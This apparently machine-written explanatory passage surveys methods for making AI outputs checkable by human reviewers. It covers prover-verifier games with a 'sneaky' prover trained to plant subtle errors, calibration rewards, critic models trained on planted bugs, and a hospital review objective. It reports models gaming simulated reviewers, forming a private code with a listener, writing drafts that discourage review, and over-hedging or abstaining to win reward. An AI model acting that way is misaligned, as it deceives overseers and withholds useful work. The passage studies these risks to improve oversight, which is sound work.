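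Training aims for completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover can always give a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get an incorrect one accepted. Kirchner's group proved that an idealised version of the game is in equilibrium exactly when both properties hold, though real models only approach this.

In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution and made 15,983 judgements. Half the solutions were correct. Training the prover for correctness alone made its solutions accurate but long and eventually almost unintelligible, and contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them. With the helpful prover, contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful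 prover solved many more problems.

The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's own mistakes, so the test is more realistic than one with errors edited in. But the study reports only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether contractors caught more errors or accepted more right solutions. School maths also has unusually clear answers, and the method requires knowing them.

The sneaky role is itself a concern. People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds, although this result comes from a flawed pilot. Ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected their judgments. But the helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different instructions, so a company that sold it would be selling a model trained to write subtle errors.

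In the same pilot, Kirchner's group tested a version without roles, in which the prover was rewarded only for the verifier's approval. The verifiers became somewhat harder to fool, but people got no better at judging the solutions. The pilot is too weak to show that approval alone is a poor reward, though its results fit that expectation.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried another way to make outputs readable. They rewarded a model both for correctness and for writing that a second model couldn't distinguish from a person's. In a simple test of whether models exploit flaws in their reward, this nearly eliminated the exploitation. But text that reads like a person's can still be hard to check, so this method is at best a partial substitute for a verifier.

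### Separating the solver from the explanation

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that Kirchner's helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for a prover trained for correctness alone. This loss of accuracy is the "legibility tax". A company might well refuse to accept it, especially if its competitors also refuse.

Kim and Lee split the prover into two models, a solver and a translator. They first trained the solver for correctness alone and then left it unchanged. The translator rewrote each solution so that a small verifier could check it, and had to keep the solver's final answer. As in the original game, a sneaky version of the translator produced arguments for wrong answers, and the verifier learned to distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

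| Model | Share of maths problems right |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so there was almost no loss of accuracy. The gap probably overstates the translator's advantage over the ordinary game, because the provers in that game could not reason before writing their proofs. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have hurt the provers' performance.

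They did no human study, so nobody knows whether people can check the translations more easily. The translations did get shorter and more structured.

The reward is also poorly suited to the 43% of problems that the solver got wrong. The translator had to keep the wrong answer, so a reviewer would want the translation to make the mistake obvious, but the reward does little to encourage this. The translator wrote four versions of each solution, and any version that the verifier rated less convincing than average received −2, even when the answer was wrong. The more convincing versions of a wrong answer also lost points, but with four versions they could lose at most about 1.7. A better reward would favour the version in which the verifier found the error.

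### Rewards for honest confidence

A model can also learn to state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence, c, between 0 and 1. They called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and its reward was

reward = r − (c − r)²

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer given with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer given with no confidence earns 0.

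If a model states its true chance p of being right, it scores p² on average, so it does best by giving its most likely answer. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, scores 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, is perfectly calibrated but scores zero. This result depends on the choice of penalty. With a logarithmic penalty, another common way to score forecasts, the 60% answer would score 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, and the wrong answer would score higher.

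The next table compares this reward with ordinary training on correctness. Both models learned from questions whose supporting paragraphs the researchers had sometimes removed.

| | Correctness only | With calibration reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on six other sets of questions | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on those sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
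| AUC on those sets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The model's confidence went from useless to fairly useful with almost no loss of accuracy. But an AUC of 0.69 is still modest, and on unfamiliar questions the model's confidence was off by 21 percentage points on average. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) repeats the basic argument that models have an incentive to guess when they get no reward for admitting doubt.

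No reviewer takes part in this training. It makes the number honest and leaves open what a doctor does on reading "60%".

### Critics trained on planted bugs

Developers can train a second model to find fault with the output instead of changing the model that writes it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained one such model, CriticGPT, on planted errors. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the code, and CriticGPT learned to write the kind they ranked highly.

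The planted bug gave contractors a definite standard for grading critiques. On unmodified code, they agreed less about which critique was better, and critics trained only on that code did much worse.

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes on each review. On code with natural errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Each comment quoted the code it referred to, so a reader could check the objection against that line.

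The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the length of its critiques, and longer ones identified more real bugs but also included more false ones. Contractors who started from the critic's comments reported fewer false bugs than the critic alone and caught about as many real ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, much like the developers in Tufano's experiment who stayed close to the lines GPT-4 had flagged.

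The researchers also tested the critic beyond code, on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless. They sent each answer it criticised to another person, along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, that person found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The critiques were therefore worth reading, even though about three in four didn't reveal a serious problem.

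More recent critics mostly help other models. *Critique-Coder* (2025) rewarded a model for judging solutions correctly as well as for writing them. The model scored 2.4 points higher on a coding benchmark than one trained only to write solutions, but training on critiques alone did worse than ordinary training. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), small trained critics raised six coding agents' solve rates on software problems by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points.

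Such gains aren't guaranteed. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) found that a critic guiding an automated search for good machine-learning models can make the results worse, especially when it is weak or its assumptions don't suit the task. The paper recommends comparing any critic with no critic before trusting it. Critics that advise people need the same comparison, which should include how many correct outputs reviewers reject.

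### An example objective

These methods each reward part of what a reviewer needs. A fuller objective would score what happens when a reviewer meets the output:

score = right outputs accepted − a × wrong outputs accepted − b × right outputs rejected − t × minutes of review

Wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects score zero. Suppose a hospital decides that sending one wrong draft is as bad as ten good drafts are good (a = 10), that losing a good draft cancels out one good draft sent (b = 1), and that ten minutes of a doctor's time are worth one good draft (t = 0.1). Here are two invented models, each with 100 drafts:

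| | Points each | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drafts accepted | +1 | 92 | 86 |
| Wrong drafts accepted | −10 | 5 | 2 |
| Right drafts rejected | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Wrong drafts rejected | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Minutes of review | −0.1 | 100 | 150 |
| Score | | 30 | 47 |

Model A gets 94% of its drafts right, compared with 90% for Model B. Its drafts also take less time to review, and doctors approve more of them (97% compared with 88%), so training on accuracy, speed or approval would favour Model A. But out of 100 drafts from each model, doctors catch only one of Model A's six errors and eight of Model B's ten. Model B scores higher if a wrong draft counts for more than about 4.3 good ones. A wrong reply about a runny nose may count for less than that, in which case the hospital should prefer Model A.

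No published method seems to train on this whole objective. LACIE comes closest because its ranking covers the first three terms, but it leaves out time, and its listener is a model rather than a person. Kirchner's group measured how long contractors took to judge solutions correctly but didn't reward the prover for saving them time.

Including review time in the score is risky because reviews are quickest when the doctor doesn't read the draft, so a model could gain points by writing drafts that discourage reading. The penalty for wrong drafts that the doctor accepts works against this, but only if somebody finds out that they were wrong. A safer version would count time only on drafts with known answers, and give credit for speed only when the doctor decided correctly.

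### How such training could go wrong

Real doctors can't judge the millions of outputs that training may require, so developers would use a simulated reviewer for most of them. A model can then learn to produce outputs that satisfy only the simulated reviewer. Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, showed this in a simple game. A speaker had to describe one of three pictures of coloured shapes so that a simulated listener could pick it out. With a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens, the speaker succeeded 98% of the time with the listener it had trained with and 37% of the time with new listeners, where guessing would give 33%. The pair had in effect developed a private code, in which only 1% of the speaker's words had anything to do with shapes or colours.

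Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the listener's overconfidence in its interpretation, even when a message looked like nothing in its training. They then averaged the judgements of up to 30 listeners, each trained on different examples. The listeners disagreed about strange messages, so the speaker gained less from sending them. With 30 listeners, 48% of the speaker's words were relevant, and it did far better with listeners it had not trained with. LACIE used a single listener throughout, and its small human test suggests this was good enough for trivia. A hospital would want several simulated doctors for training, and others kept back for testing.

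A model can also score well without being useful by hedging. LACIE ranks a wrong answer that the listener rejects as highly as a right answer that it accepts, so a model can get the top rank for a wrong answer by adding a disclaimer. This may be partly why abstention rose so much. Two of the larger models abstained on about a third of questions, although the versions of those models already trained for conversation abstained on less than 10%.

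The example objective gives no points for a rejected error, but it can still make a model too cautious. Suppose the model can decline to write a draft and score zero. Ignoring review time, if doctors react to its drafts as they do to Model A's, a draft is worth offering only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. If they react as they do to Model B's, the threshold falls to 69%. A model whose errors are easy to catch can therefore attempt harder drafts, which is perhaps the best commercial argument for training models this way.

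Simulated reviewers also differ from people in ways that are hard to predict. LACIE's listener accepted 76% of the model's right answers before training but only 55% after, which suggested that the model had become too cautious. People accepted 84% before and 81% after, so the listener's error was harmless in this case. In Wen's programming task, the automatic reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), but people's error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after the model was trained on that reward. Close agreement on ordinary outputs is little protection, because training favours whatever outputs the simulated reviewer overrates.

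Developers therefore have to test each newly trained model on real reviewers, using outputs that the developers already know to be right or wrong. Those reviewers' decisions, and the ones doctors make every day, could then become training data.

### What a rejection has to record

Reviewers often reject an output for reasons other than an error. Angel Ortmann Lee, one of the researchers behind Duolingo's fake cheating alerts, gives an example in the conference talk *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026). Duolingo's software looks for headphones, which test takers may not use. Proctors used to answer only one yes-or-no question, whether to flag the session. If the software had spotted a hearing aid, a fair proctor answered no, and the system could record that as a detection error even though the software had correctly found something that looked like an earphone. Training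 on that answer would have taught the software to overlook such objects.

Duolingo separated the question of whether the software identified the object correctly from the question of whether the test taker broke a rule. When the object is a hearing aid, the identification is correct but the test taker has broken no rule. Duolingo trains the detector only on the first answer and lets only the second affect the test taker.

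A hospital could separate the same two judgements about a drafted reply:

| Is the draft accurate? | Should it go out? | Example | What training should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A correct answer about opening hours | Write more like this |
| Yes | No | A correct biopsy result that the doctor would rather give by phone | The facts are right, but this message needs a person |
| No | After a correction | A wrong appointment date | The date is wrong and the rest is fine |
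| No | No | Advice on stomach viruses for a child with ketoacidosis | The draft missed an emergency |

If the doctor had only one accept button and one reject button, the second and fourth rows would look identical. The record also needs the exact draft the doctor saw, the sentence they marked as wrong, and the chart entry or fact that shows the error. Someone else can then use that entry or fact to confirm the error before the model learns from it.

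Acceptances should be recorded just as carefully. Lee points out that people often accept an output and then rewrite or delete it. A system that records only the click would count these failures as successes, so it should also save the difference between the draft and the message sent. This would still miss some errors, because many doctors in Biro's experiment edited a faulty draft but left the serious error in place.

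Errors that nobody notices are the hardest to keep out of the training data. The doctor in the earlier example, who catches 60% of unsafe drafts, accepts 91 of every hundred drafts, and about three of those are unsafe. Training on acceptance would reward the model for all three, and they are the kind of error this doctor tends to miss. The two questions and the marked sentence would help to identify the five or so safe drafts among the nine rejected, but no form can record an error that the doctor didn't see.

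In Duolingo's experiment, proctors at first accepted half of the fake alerts, so a detector trained to treat their decisions as correct would have learned that half of those innocent people were cheating. A hospital can plant errors to measure how often reviewers accept mistakes, but to correct the training data it would also need experts to reread a random sample of accepted drafts with the chart open. For the doctor above, the experts would read about 33 drafts for each unsafe one they found.
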